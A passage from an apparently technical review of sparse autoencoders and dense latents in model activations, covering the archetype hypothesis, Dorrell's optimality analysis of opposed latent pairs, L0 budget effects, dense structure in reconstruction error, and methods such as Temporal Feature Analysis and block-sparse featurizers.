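Fel and colleagues present three observations from the last layer, and they describe them as compatible with the hypothesis rather than as proof.

Fel and colleagues compared two ways of moving from one token's activation vector to another's. A straight line soon left the region where real activations lie, while a curved path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. But the curved path would stay close to the data in almost any dataset, because it passes through real tokens by construction. The straight line is a problem for the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which the activations form a single Minkowski sum of convex shapes. Such a sum is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The observation fits only if different tokens use different tiles, so that the activations form a collection of separate convex pieces. They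 allow for this, but then the curved paths no longer distinguish their account from a sparse one.

They also reconstructed the patches of single images from mixtures of a few archetypes. Ten archetypes per image gave a lower error than the autoencoder, even though the mixtures were more constrained. However, the comparison favours the archetypes because they were fitted to each image separately, whereas the autoencoder uses the same 32,000 directions for all images. Mixtures of ten points lie in a flat space of at most nine dimensions, and principal component analysis with nine components always fits the patches at least as well. The result therefore shows that the patches of one image occupy few dimensions. Evidence that mixing archetypes is the right description would require showing that the archetypes are almost as accurate as principal components.

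Finally, groups of archetypes were active together, and these groups could correspond to tiles. But Fel and colleagues sorted the archetypes by clustering before looking for groups, and clustering tends to produce visible blocks even in unstructured data. The conference version made such blocks a third condition of the hypothesis, which the revised definition drops.

If features are directions, as the linear account holds, pushing the activations further along one should keep strengthening the feature. The archetype hypothesis instead predicts that the effect should peak when the activations reach the archetype and then fade. Fel and colleagues note that steering language models with autoencoder latents often stops working, or even backfires, when researchers push too hard. This is consistent with the archetype hypothesis, but also with the simpler explanation that large changes of any kind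 damage the model.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the tiles may be impossible to recover from one layer's activations. A rectangle is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment, but we can split the horizontal segment into two shorter ones in any proportion and get the same rectangle. Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers would need other information, such as the attention weights and earlier layers. They call the proposal a working hypothesis based on observations of one model, and don't claim that their results contradict the linear representation hypothesis.

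### From three latents to a general claim

The dictionary satisfies the sparsity condition as Fel and colleagues state it, since it uses only about eight latents per token. If each of the three position latents fired on half of all tokens, together they would account for an average of 1.5 of those eight. The position latents conflict only with the stricter condition that every feature must be rare.

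Position is therefore the only basis for calling DINOv2 "partly dense". The description is plausible because the classifiers and the autoencoder both identify position, and some of the densest latents in GPT-2 Small also track it. But position is the property most likely to be dense in any transformer that labels its tokens by position, so it is a poor guide to how much else is dense. The position plane takes up two of DINOv2's 768 dimensions, and sparse features could still account for nearly all the rest.

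The study also lacks the checks that made the Gemma 2 results more convincing. Fel and colleagues did not remove the position plane and train a new autoencoder, which should eliminate all three outliers if they depend on it. They also did not change a patch's position signal to see whether this affects the model's later layers or the depth and segmentation readouts. Allowing more latents per token, such as 32 instead of eight, would show whether weaker signals also produce dense latents. The most informative test of the general claim would use vision transformers with rotary embeddings, which do not add a position vector to each patch. If dense position latents appeared there too, they would have to come from the network's computation, since they would not be in the activations at the start.

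## When the training objective produces dense latents

The autoencoder's small budget, as well as the model itself, affects how many dense latents appear in DINOv2, where the count is three. Both may also affect other properties of dense latents, such as their opposed pairs. Two ways to check are to derive which code the training objective favours for data simple enough to allow an exact solution, and to train autoencoders on artificial data with known features.

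### At most two latents for a single line

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, William Dorrell takes the first approach, using the L1 version of the objective. The latents $z_d$ are non-negative, their directions $w_d$ have unit length, and $b$ is the decoder's bias. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big\|x - b - \sum_d z_d w_d\Big\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_d z_d\right].$$

Dorrell leaves out the encoder, so each latent can take whatever non-negative value is best for each data point. He also assumes the data lie on one line, so each data point is a single number. Each latent can point only up or down the line, but it isn't obvious how many latents the best code needs. For example, a distant cluster of points might need its own latent.

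Dorrell proves that two latents are always enough. With the best dictionary substituted in, the conditions for an optimum, for latent $d$ and data point $i$, are

$$\mu_d - \alpha_d a_i = p_{d,i}, \qquad p_{d,i} \ge 0, \qquad p_{d,i}\, z_{d,i} = 0 .$$

Here $\mu_d$ is the latent's total activation and $\alpha_d$ is another number specific to that latent. The number $a_i$ depends on the data point but is the same for all latents, and $p_{d,i}$ can be positive only where the latent is off. The argument is then:

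1. Wherever latent $d$ is active, $p_{d,i} = 0$, so $a_i = \mu_d / \alpha_d$.
2. Two latents with different ratios can therefore never be active on the same data point.
3. If their $\alpha$ values have the same sign, the condition $p_{d,i} \ge 0$ forces the ratios to be equal.
4. So there are at most two groups of latents, one for each direction along the line.

Latents in the same group can be copies of each other or divide the data points between them, but a single latent could achieve the same result. When Dorrell optimised ten latents on this kind of data, only two became active, and their values matched his formula.

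### When one latent is enough

Dorrell defines the sparsity $q$ of a variable as the share of data points at which the variable has its minimum value. For a feature that is zero when absent and never negative, $q$ is one minus the feature's density.

Suppose the code has one latent, pointing up the line, and the bias is a distance $\delta$ above the minimum. A higher bias saves $2\lambda\delta$ on every data point where the latent is active, because the latent has less left to represent. It adds a squared error of $\delta^2$ on every data point at the minimum. The best compromise is

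$$\delta = \lambda\,\frac{1-q}{q} .$$

A second latent, pointing down, could correct this error. A small activation $z$ would reduce the squared error by about $2\delta z$ and add $2\lambda z$ to the penalty, so the second latent lowers the loss only if $\delta > \lambda$, which means $q < \tfrac12$. A feature that is absent on 80% of tokens leaves an error of only $0.25\lambda$ and gets one latent, while a feature that is absent on 40% leaves an error of $1.5\lambda$ and gets two. The threshold of one half holds for small $\lambda$.

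The two latents may not resemble the feature. Suppose that a feature is absent on 40% of tokens and evenly spread between 0 and 1 on the rest. With a small penalty, the best bias is the median, 1/6. One latent fires above this value and the other below it. The second latent is strongest where the feature is absent, so a researcher inspecting its top examples would see only tokens without the feature. Using two latents instead of one reduces activation by only about 6%.

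One latent is enough to represent a yes-or-no property that is present on 60% of tokens, and the sparsity penalty is lowest if that latent fires on the 40% where the property is absent. A dense latent can therefore mark the absence of a common property.

Dorrell's definition also counts some rare variables as dense. For example, a variable that is 0 on 90% of tokens, 1 on 5% and −1 on 5% counts as dense because it takes its minimum value on only 5% of tokens. The best code for it is an opposed pair of latents that each fire on 5% of tokens. The objective therefore produces pairs for variables that take both signs, even if they are rarely nonzero, so pairing alone is not evidence of density.

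### Why neither latent fires more than half the time

The limit of 50% comes from the position of the bias. For a data point at distance $r = |x - b|$ from the bias, the best activation is $r - \lambda$, or zero if $r$ is smaller than $\lambda$. The resulting loss is

$$\ell(r) = \begin{cases} r^2 & r \le \lambda \\ 2\lambda r - \lambda^2 & r > \lambda . \end{cases}$$

When $\lambda$ is small, the loss is nearly proportional to a point's distance from the bias, so the average loss is lowest when the bias is near the median. At most half the data lie on either side of the median. With a larger $\lambda$, the bias can move away from the median, but points within $\lambda$ of the bias activate neither latent. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero shows that the two latents' densities differ by at most the share of points that activate neither. Each latent therefore fires on at most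 half of the data.

Dorrell says this matches a finding that dense latents in Gemma 2 are never active on more than 50% of tokens. The evidence for that limit is mixed, since Sun and colleagues describe dense latents as active on 10% to 50% of tokens but also mention earlier reports of latents active on more than 50%.

The theoretical ceiling also depends on the L1 penalty, whereas the Gemma Scope autoencoders use an L0 penalty. If each active latent adds a fixed penalty $c$ to the loss, the best bias for small $c$ is near the most common value rather than the median, because the most data points can then be reconstructed without an active latent. For example, suppose a variable has an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common, and $\sqrt{c}$ is a tenth of its mean. The best code then has a single latent that fires on 82% of data points. With a small L1 penalty,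 the best code for the same variable would have a pair of latents that each fire on almost half of the data points.

### A worked example

Suppose $x$ follows a standard normal distribution and $\lambda = 0.5$. By symmetry, the best bias for an opposed pair is 0. One latent fires when $x$ is above 0.5 and the other when it is below −0.5, so each fires on 30.9% of data points. The points in between contribute 0.031 to the loss and the others contribute 0.550, for a total of 0.581. With no latents, the loss would be 1.

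A single latent does best if the bias moves down to −0.31. It then fires whenever $x$ is above 0.19, on 42.5% of data points, and the loss is 0.731. The same calculation for other penalties gives:

| $\lambda$ | Density of each latent in the pair | Loss with the pair | Density of the best single latent | Loss with the single latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48% | 0.077 | 90% | 0.170 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.581 | 43% | 0.731 |
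| 1 | 16% | 0.849 | 18% | 0.916 |

A pair of latents always achieves a lower loss than a single latent, but the difference shrinks as the penalty grows. With a weak penalty, a single latent would fire on 90% of data points, so a density well above one half may mean that training failed to pair the latent with a second one.

### Latents that can be negative

If latents may take either sign and the penalty applies to their absolute values, one latent can replace the pair. In the example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is still 0.581, and the single latent fires on 61.7% of data points, the sum of the pair's densities. The ban on negative values therefore causes the pairing but not the density.

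Dorrell credits Sun and colleagues with showing this in practice, writing that the pairs disappeared in autoencoders with AbsoluteTopK, which keeps the latents with the largest absolute values. However, the June 2025 preprint by Sun and colleagues reports results only for JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders. The abstracts of two related workshop papers, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* and the one by Stolfo and colleagues, don't mention signed latents. The result may come from the conference version, since the third-party summary of that version also describes it. It agrees with the theory but needs better documentation before it can count as independent evidence.

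*AbsTopK* (2025) reports that signed latents outperformed TopK and JumpReLU latents on probing and steering tasks in four language models, and gives an example of a latent that represents two contrasting concepts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed the activations of Pythia 160M and DINOv2 less accurately than TopK did, and suggests that differences in training may explain why this contradicts the earlier results.

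Checking whether pairs disappear would be a poor test for dense features, because a signed latent can also merge two unrelated sparse features that lie along the same line. If one feature is present on 8% of tokens and the other on a different 8%, the merged latent has a density of 16% and counts as dense, although neither feature does. The signed latent's values are more useful. If both features have strength 1 when present, the values have an excess kurtosis of about 3.3, compared with 0 for a normal variable. The researcher could also check whether the positive and negative examples are opposite values of one property.

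*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows that the absence of a pair is just as hard to interpret. It examined two autoencoders trained on a small model with known features, some of which pointed in opposite directions along the same line. In five such cases, the autoencoder learned only one latent for the line. That latent's direction matched both features almost perfectly, ignoring sign, but the latent fired for only one of them. Dorrell's theory predicts two latents for such a line. In practice, an unpaired latent may therefore lie along a line that the network uses in both directions.

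### What happens in very wide dictionaries

One latent for a combination of features takes less total activation than a separate latent for each. For two perpendicular features that each contribute one unit, the total is about 1.41 instead of 2. With enough latents, the best code therefore activates at most one latent for each data point. Dorrell shows that the number of latents needed depends on how many rays (half-lines starting at the bias) it takes to cover all the data further than $\lambda$ from the bias. A line consists of two rays and a cross of four, and when he trained 30 latents on cross-shaped data, only four became active.

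A wide enough dictionary could split a real dense signal across many latents. Each latent would represent one value of the signal together with one combination of sparse features, so none would fire often. If dense latents disappeared in a much larger dictionary, that alone would not show that the network lacked a dense signal.

The survival of dense latents in large dictionaries is more informative. The latents along the first principal component of Gemma 2 persisted in a dictionary of a million latents, even though the objective rewards splitting them. This is probably because a signal that varies independently of thousands of sparse features forms far more combinations with them than any practical dictionary can hold. Survival is therefore better evidence that a latent represents a separate signal than that it stands in for a few dozen sparse features.

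### A sparsity budget that is too small

Dorrell's results describe the best solution for a given penalty. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied what happens when the number of active latents does not match the number of active features. They used artificial activations built from perpendicular features, so they knew the correct dictionary and the true L0.

Their smallest test had five features, each present on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. One feature, $f_0$, tended to co-occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. The researchers then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features gained a component of $f_0$. When the correlations were negative, the latents gained a negative component of $f_0$.

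Mixing reduces the error because it lets one latent partly represent two features. Suppose feature A is present on 80% of the tokens that have feature B, both have a strength of 1, and the budget allows only one active latent on each of these tokens. A latent pointing exactly along B leaves an average squared error of 0.8. Tilting it 41° towards A reduces the error to 0.09, but the latent no longer represents B alone.

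A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with firing probabilities from 34.5% down to 5%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put its true L0 at 11, although the probabilities they list add up to 9.9. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most frequent features were affected most. The squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum when L0 is set too low. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training did not fully correct the latents, but lowering it from 20 to 11 led to the correct features.

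Setting L0 too low cannot explain a general excess of dense latents. The latents' densities must add up to L0, so with an L0 of 5 they fire less than half as often, on average, as the features they should represent. A low L0 does make the direction of a dense latent less reliable, because the latents for frequent features mix features the most. This may be one reason so many of Gemma 2's dense latents fit none of the proposed classes.

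These experiments also show that an autoencoder can recover dense features. About 40 of the 50 features were dense by the usual 10% cut-off, and an autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered them all. None was a natural candidate for an opposed pair, because each was absent from more than half of the inputs and never negative.

### A budget that is too large

With an L0 of 18, the autoencoder in the larger test had to activate about seven more latents per input than there were active features. The average density rose from 22% to 36%, so part of the density came from the L0 setting alone. Many latents were still correct, but others mixed features in solutions that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call degenerate.

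Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but one possible proxy is the average absolute cosine similarity between latents. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, and in the artificial data this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 tasks that used a few latents to detect a known property also peaked near an L0 of 200.

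If that estimate is roughly right, an excessive L0 budget probably does not explain dense latents in autoencoders with an L0 below 100, which are common in public collections. It remains a plausible explanation at larger budgets, and the best L0 may differ between layers and dictionary sizes. The similarity measure cannot be used to determine whether the dense latents are correct, because it averages over half a billion pairs of latents and a few dozen opposed pairs barely change the result.

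A single budget can also be too large for some latents and too small for others. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations onto the latents' directions. With an L0 of 750, most projections were closer to zero than with an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but a large group was above 10. They suspect that BatchTopK's shared threshold made some latents fire too often and others too rarely. A histogram of these projections doesn't measure how often each latent fires, so it is only indirect evidence about density. JumpReLU autoencoders, which have no shared threshold, performed much better on the detection tasks at high L0.

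### Density from a mismatch with the training data

Latents can also become dense when researchers apply an autoencoder to activations unlike those it was trained on. Dorrell applied an autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small to the model's other layers. One latent that fired on 1% to 3% of tokens at layer 8 fired on 84% to 99% at layer 10, where the autoencoder no longer reconstructed the activations at all. At layer 8, another latent fired on 9% to 22% of tokens late in the text, but at layer 4 it fired on nearly all tokens after the fortieth. A shift in the average activation between layers could have pushed these latents above their thresholds.

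Differences between collections of English text seem less harmful. Dorrell tested whether pairs of latents satisfied his conditions for an optimal dictionary. He found no violations on the web text used for training, C4, English Wikipedia or the mixed collection called the Pile, but he did find violations on French, German and computer code. Sun and colleagues used web text both to train their own autoencoders and to measure density, so this kind of mismatch probably does not explain their dense latents.

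### Which observations still point to the model

Several properties of dense latents would appear even if the network had no dense feature. The objective produces opposed pairs of latents for both rare and common two-sided variables, and in the best code the two latents in a pair never fire together. With an L1 penalty, neither fires on more than 50% of inputs. The number of dense latents depends on the penalty, the budget and the threshold, so a high count is also weak evidence that the network has a dense feature.

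However, the objective does not explain why opposed pairs in Gemma 2 are concentrated among the frequent latents, because it would also produce pairs for rare variables that take both signs. The scarcity of rare pairs therefore suggests that most rare features have only one sign, which is a property of the activations. The scarcity could also arise because training missed the rarer partners, as it did in the small model with known features.

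A high combined density for a pair of latents shows that the activations vary along that direction on many tokens, as long as the budget is not excessive and the autoencoder matches the data. In the worked example, the two latents fire on 62% of data points because 62% lie more than $\lambda$ from the bias. If the data stayed close to one value on most tokens, the same objective would produce rare latents. The variation along the direction could still come from many overlapping sparse features.

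The retraining experiment and the agreement between random seeds both concern the subspace rather than individual latents, and the training objective alone explains neither result. The confidence pair at layer 25 is also supported by its measured effect on the output. An autoencoder could create a pair of latents along an arbitrary line, but it could not make that line affect the language model's confidence.

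## What sparse dictionaries leave out, and methods that add a dense part

Dense latents come from the part of the activations that an autoencoder reconstructs. The reconstruction error could contain more dense structure, because when variation is spread over many directions, activating any single latent reduces the error only slightly. Some researchers have examined that error directly, and others have built dictionaries in which one part has no sparsity limit.

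### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error they could predict from the activation vector with a fixed linear rule. For an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, they fitted a matrix $B$ that splits the error in two:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + n(x).$$

$Bx$ is the linear error, and the remainder $n(x)$ is the nonlinear error. In public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the linear error explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the total error, with smaller shares for wider dictionaries and higher L0. Shrinkage does not account for the linear error. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals, but an error caused only by shrinkage would point along $x$, and the linear error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with $x$.

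Being able to predict the error linearly from $x$ is not evidence that the error contains dense components. If the autoencoder has no latent for a feature with direction $y$, the feature's contribution ends up in the error, and projecting $x$ onto $y$ recovers that contribution, apart from cross-talk. This works equally well for a feature that has a value of 10 on 1% of tokens and for one whose value varies on every token.

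Dictionary size separates the two cases better, because a wider dictionary has latents for more of the rare features, while a dense part that no latent can capture should stay in the error. Engels and colleagues write the error of an autoencoder that has learned the $m$ most common features as

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x) + \sum_{i > m} w_i\, y_i .$$

The last term contains the features the autoencoder has not learned, and $\text{Introduced}(x)$ contains the autoencoder's mistakes on the features it has learned. They argue that the linear error consists mostly of the unlearned features and $\text{Dense}(x)$, and that the nonlinear error consists mostly of $\text{Introduced}(x)$.

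At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. The total error fell, but a power law fitted to it levelled off above the nonlinear error. The gap between the two levels is the estimate of $\text{Dense}(x)$. On this account, the nonlinear error mainly reflects the autoencoder's mistakes rather than the dense component.

To check the method, the team used an autoencoder's reconstructions, whose features were all known, in place of real activations and added known amounts of Gaussian noise. The estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with this noise. The method did not work when they built the activations from random directions instead of the autoencoder's own, so it depends on real activations resembling the autoencoder's reconstructions.

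The gap is weak evidence for a dense component for two other reasons. Its estimate relies on extrapolating beyond the largest available dictionaries, where a very long tail of rare features could look like a constant. The comparison also kept L0 near 60, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on the smaller Gemma 2 2B pointed to an L0 of about 200. If about 200 sparse features are active on a typical token, an autoencoder limited to 60 will leave out many of them however wide it is, and much of what it leaves out will be linearly predictable.

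Training a new autoencoder on each part of the error gave a less clear result. The autoencoder left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. Latents from the linear error were about five percentage points more interpretable. If the linear error were mainly a modest number of missing sparse features, we would expect the new autoencoder to leave much less than 54% unexplained. The result is consistent with dense variation, but also with a huge number of rare features.

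Both parts of the reconstruction error affect the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction and inserted the result into Gemma 2 9B, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A slower search for the best active latents reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

Their $\text{Dense}(x)$ also differs from the dense term in the mixed model. They define it as anything that does not fit in a low-dimensional linear subspace, while the mixed model has only a few dense directions. They also excluded the first 200 tokens of every text to reduce the effect of position, which is one of the best candidates for a low-dimensional dense signal.

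### Variation spread over many directions

If dense variation is spread over enough directions, a sparsity penalty can remove almost all of it from the reconstruction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* proves this for a simplified activation

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

The first term is a stable cue, such as the effect of the word "wait" in a model's written reasoning. The second represents everything that differs between pieces of reasoning. It is Gaussian, with variance spread evenly over $k - 1$ directions perpendicular to the cue and to each other. The dictionary contains exactly the right directions, so any loss must come from the penalty.

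With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best code subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of every coefficient and sets the coefficient to zero if nothing is left. The cue's coefficient becomes $\max(a - \lambda/2,\, 0)$. The expected squared length that survives in the other directions is at most

$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. The cue keeps 81% of its squared length. A direct calculation for the varying part gives:

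| Directions that share the variation | Squared length kept | Tokens on which each direction is active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 92% |
| 4 | 72% | 84% |
| 100 | 15% | 32% |
| 400 | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| 900 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

In every row, the total variance is the same and the underlying signal varies on every token. But with 400 directions, no latent would reach the usual 10% cut-off for density, and the autoencoder would lose nearly all of the signal.

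The suppression comes from the small variance in each direction, not the number of directions. If each of the 400 directions had as much variance as the single direction in the first row, each would keep 85% of its squared length. The suppression has little effect on signals such as position, which occupy only a few dimensions.

The paper proves a similar bound for TopK. With 50 active latents and 1,000 equally varying directions, the bound allows TopK to keep up to 86% of the squared length, but a direct calculation gives about 28%.

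#### Testing the latents that seem to track reasoning

The experiments behind the argument tested latents that earlier researchers might have labelled "reasoning features". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, the researchers selected the 100 latents whose activation was most elevated on written reasoning relative to ordinary web text. They then inserted into web text a few of the words or phrases most strongly associated with each latent. Between 45% and 90% of the latents activated at least slightly more as a result.

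The researchers examined 248 of the latents that did not respond. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what each one detected and to attempt two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the latent strongly, and paraphrased reasoning that barely activated it. By their criteria, none of the 248 tracked reasoning itself. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

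The tests were strict, which favoured this conclusion, because each latent was classified by the insertion method with the largest effect, and a difference of only 0.2 standard deviations was enough to count. In one case, layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on mathematics problems, 55 of the 100 latents did not respond, and only 23 showed a large effect.

More importantly, the experiments do not test the theory's central assumption that the activations also contain a distributed reasoning signal that the autoencoder discarded. They show only that the selected latents respond to cues. A direct test would compare how well a linear classifier identifies types of reasoning from the original activations, the reconstruction and the error. If the signal were mainly in the error, sparsity would be a plausible cause of the loss.

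The choice of autoencoders may also have affected the outcome. The main experiments used Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind trained with a penalty on latents that activate frequently. This penalty could have discouraged latents that stay active throughout long passages, although written reasoning may have been too rare in the training text for the penalty to matter.

### Three ways to relax the assumption

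An autoencoder can make room for dense structure in several ways, which correspond to different claims about the network:

| Method | What has no sparsity limit | Is it present on every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank plus sparse | Coefficients on a few fixed directions | Yes |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | The part of an activation that earlier tokens predict | Yes, but its directions can change with the text |
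| Block-Sparse Featurizers | Coordinates inside a block that is on | No, each block is normally off |

Only the low-rank method matches the mixed model directly. Block-Sparse Featurizers make the sparse units larger, which is compatible with a network that has no dense features.

### A low-rank part plus a sparse part

Engels and colleagues point to robust principal component analysis, which Emmanuel Candès and others proposed in 2011, as a classic way to separate dense and sparse structure. It takes a table of data $M$, here with one row per token and one column per neuron, and writes it as $M = L + S$. The table $L$ has low rank, which means that all its rows lie in a space of few dimensions. The table $S$ has few non-zero entries. The method minimises

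$$\|L\|_* + \lambda \|S\|_1 ,$$

where $\|L\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$ and $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $S$. Here is an example with four tokens and four neurons:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&2&2&2\\ -1&-1&5&-1\\ 3&3&3&3\\ 1&-3&1&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2&2&2&2\\ -1&-1&-1&-1\\ 3&3&3&3\\ 1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&6&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&-4&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

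The first table on the right is a single direction, $(1,1,1,1)$, with a different coefficient on every token. The second contains two isolated spikes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this split has the lowest possible total, 12.7, compared with 15.8 for putting everything in $L$ and 17 for putting everything in $S$. Without a sparse part, the best single direction would be roughly $(0.44, 0.42, 0.66, 0.44)$, because the spike of 6 pulls it towards the third neuron.

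The method is poorly suited to features in superposition, because its sparse part consists of single neurons on single tokens. A rare feature usually involves many neurons, so when it is active on a token, it fills that token's whole row of the table. Massive activations fit the sparse part much better, because they occur in one or two dimensions on a few tokens.

An autoencoder for the mixed model would therefore need a dictionary for its sparse part:

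$$\hat{x}_t = \mu + U b_t + D f_t .$$

The matrix $U$ has only a few columns, and their coefficients $b_t$ can take either sign and have no penalty. The latents $f_t$ are sparse as usual. This would leave more active latents for sparse features. For example, if a network uses ten dense lines, each on 60% of tokens, an ordinary TopK autoencoder with 50 active latents per token uses an average of six of them for those lines. If $U$ represents the dense lines instead, all 50 are available for sparse features.

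Engels and colleagues cite a dictionary-learning method by Tasissa and others for data of this kind, and they suggest adding "low-rank dense side channels" to autoencoders. They did not build one, and such channels do not seem to have become standard in autoencoders since. They would help only with dense variation confined to a few directions.

Such a branch could also be useful without its directions being dense. Its coefficients have no penalty, so training will use it for whatever lowers the loss. If researchers set $U$ to the top principal components before training the rest, $U$ could easily include the direction of a massive activation that appears on only two tokens per text. Training both parts together should favour directions in constant use, because moving those into the branch frees the most places in the sparse budget. A histogram of each coefficient would show whether its direction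 is constantly or rarely active.

### Separating what context predicts

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) divide activations by how predictable they are. They start from the fact that an ordinary autoencoder treats every token separately. Its training objective amounts to assuming that the latents on one token are independent of those on the next, and that the number of active latents does not grow over the course of a text.

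Language-model activations do not behave this way. The preceding 500 activation vectors in a text could explain up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Part of this is due to chance, since 500 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would capture about 22% of the variance of a random vector. The estimated number of dimensions the activations occupy also rose steadily with position in the text.

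Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, writes each activation as a predictable part plus a novel part, both built from the same dictionary $D$:

1. A linear map and a ReLU turn the current activation and all the earlier ones into codes.
2. An attention layer compares the current code with the earlier ones and combines the earlier ones into a predictive code $z_{p,t}$.
3. The method subtracts $D z_{p,t}$ from the activation.
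4. An ordinary sparse encoder, TopK or BatchTopK, turns the remainder into a novel code $z_{n,t}$.

Training minimises

$$\|x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})\|^2 + \lambda\, R(z_{n,t}),$$

averaged over tokens, where $R$ is the sparsity term. It applies only to the novel code, so any number of entries in the predictive code can be active.

Calling the first part "predictable" is a slight overstatement, because the predictive code depends on the current activation as well as on earlier tokens. The attention layer uses the current activation to select which earlier tokens to use.

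#### Results on Gemma 2

Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed about as well as ordinary autoencoders. On web text, the normalised squared error was 0.139 for both Temporal Feature Analysis and BatchTopK, and 0.144 for TopK. The temporal method did somewhat better than BatchTopK on stories (0.139 against 0.152) and slightly worse on source code (0.152 against 0.149). Because it has an extra code with no sparsity limit, similar accuracy is a gain in efficiency only if its novel code uses fewer active latents.

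The predictive code contained structure that the ordinary latents lacked. Lubana and colleagues generated 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. Predictive codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while ordinary latents showed little similarity within events. In conversations, the predictive code separated the user's words from the assistant's. It also linked the right words in sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb.

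Some of this smoothness comes from the method itself, because any weighted average of earlier tokens changes slowly. A running average of ordinary latents would be a fair baseline. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Gemma 2 2B read a list of words produced by a random walk on a small graph, from which the model learns which words are neighbours. Changing the last activation according to the predictive code shifted the model's next-word predictions towards the expected neighbours for four of nine target words. The other codes did not achieve this.

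#### A large offset in the predictive part

The predictive part accounted for about 80% of the reconstruction's length on web text but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 66% for the novel part. However, the novel part had a much higher normalised error by itself, 4.28 compared with the predictive part's 0.49.

These numbers are consistent if the predictive part supplies a large offset, nearly the same on every token. Leaving out an offset produces a large error but does not affect a measure of variance. Other studies have found a large shared mean in language-model activations, and the objective above has no bias term to represent it. The predictive code must also contain something that varies, because its similarity still followed the events in the stories after the researchers subtracted the average code. Retraining with a bias term would show how much of the 80%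 remains.

#### Why slow does not mean dense

Temporal Feature Analysis includes an always-present part, but that part may not consist of the fixed directions in the mixed model. For example, the language of a French text is predictable on every token after the first few, yet the latent for French would rarely be active in a collection of mostly English text. A signal about the model's confidence, on the other hand, can have a value on every token but change too fast to predict from context.

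The researchers describe the predictive code as dense but low-rank in practice. They found low rank in the attention patterns and similarity matrices of individual texts, and they shrank the attention layer with little loss of accuracy. Neither finding shows that all texts share one small subspace. One test would be to collect the predictive parts from thousands of unrelated texts, subtract their mean, and compare the main directions with the dense latents that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2.

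The division between the two parts also depends on training. Early on, the novel part explains most of the activation, and in successful runs the predictive part later becomes dominant. In some runs, the novel part suddenly became dominant again and left the predictive part useless. This happened rarely with Gemma but often with Llama until the team replaced TopK with BatchTopK. The novel part also became dominant at a layer about four fifths of the way through Llama. Lubana and colleagues suspect that late layers discard context they no longer need, so ordinary autoencoders may suit them better.

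### Blocks that switch on together

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has developed a method for features that have several dimensions but are absent from most inputs. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace the single directions of an autoencoder with blocks. Each block is a small set of directions that spans a subspace, and an activation is a sum of points from a few of these subspaces:

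$$x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g + \varepsilon .$$

$D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ is a short list of coordinates, $S$ is the set of blocks that are on, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The coordinates can be positive or negative, and using all of them carries no penalty.

They tested three versions. The simplest computes the coordinates of all the blocks, keeps the $k$ blocks whose lists $z_g$ are longest as vectors, and minimises the squared reconstruction error. The Grassmannian version does the same but keeps the directions within each block perpendicular. The group-lasso version has no fixed $k$. It adds a penalty on the lengths and shrinks each block by

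$$z_g \;\to\; \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\|z_g\|},\, 0\right) z_g ,$$

so a block switches off if its length is below $\theta$. All three depend only on the length of $z_g$, so rotating the coordinates within a block changes nothing.

A block with two coordinates can exactly represent a feature shaped like a circle, such as the orientation of a curve. An ordinary autoencoder can instead use 12 latents spaced 30° apart and activate only the nearest one, which leaves an average squared error of 2.3%. This is a good solution when only a few latents can be active at once, but it splits one feature into 12, which researchers call tiling.

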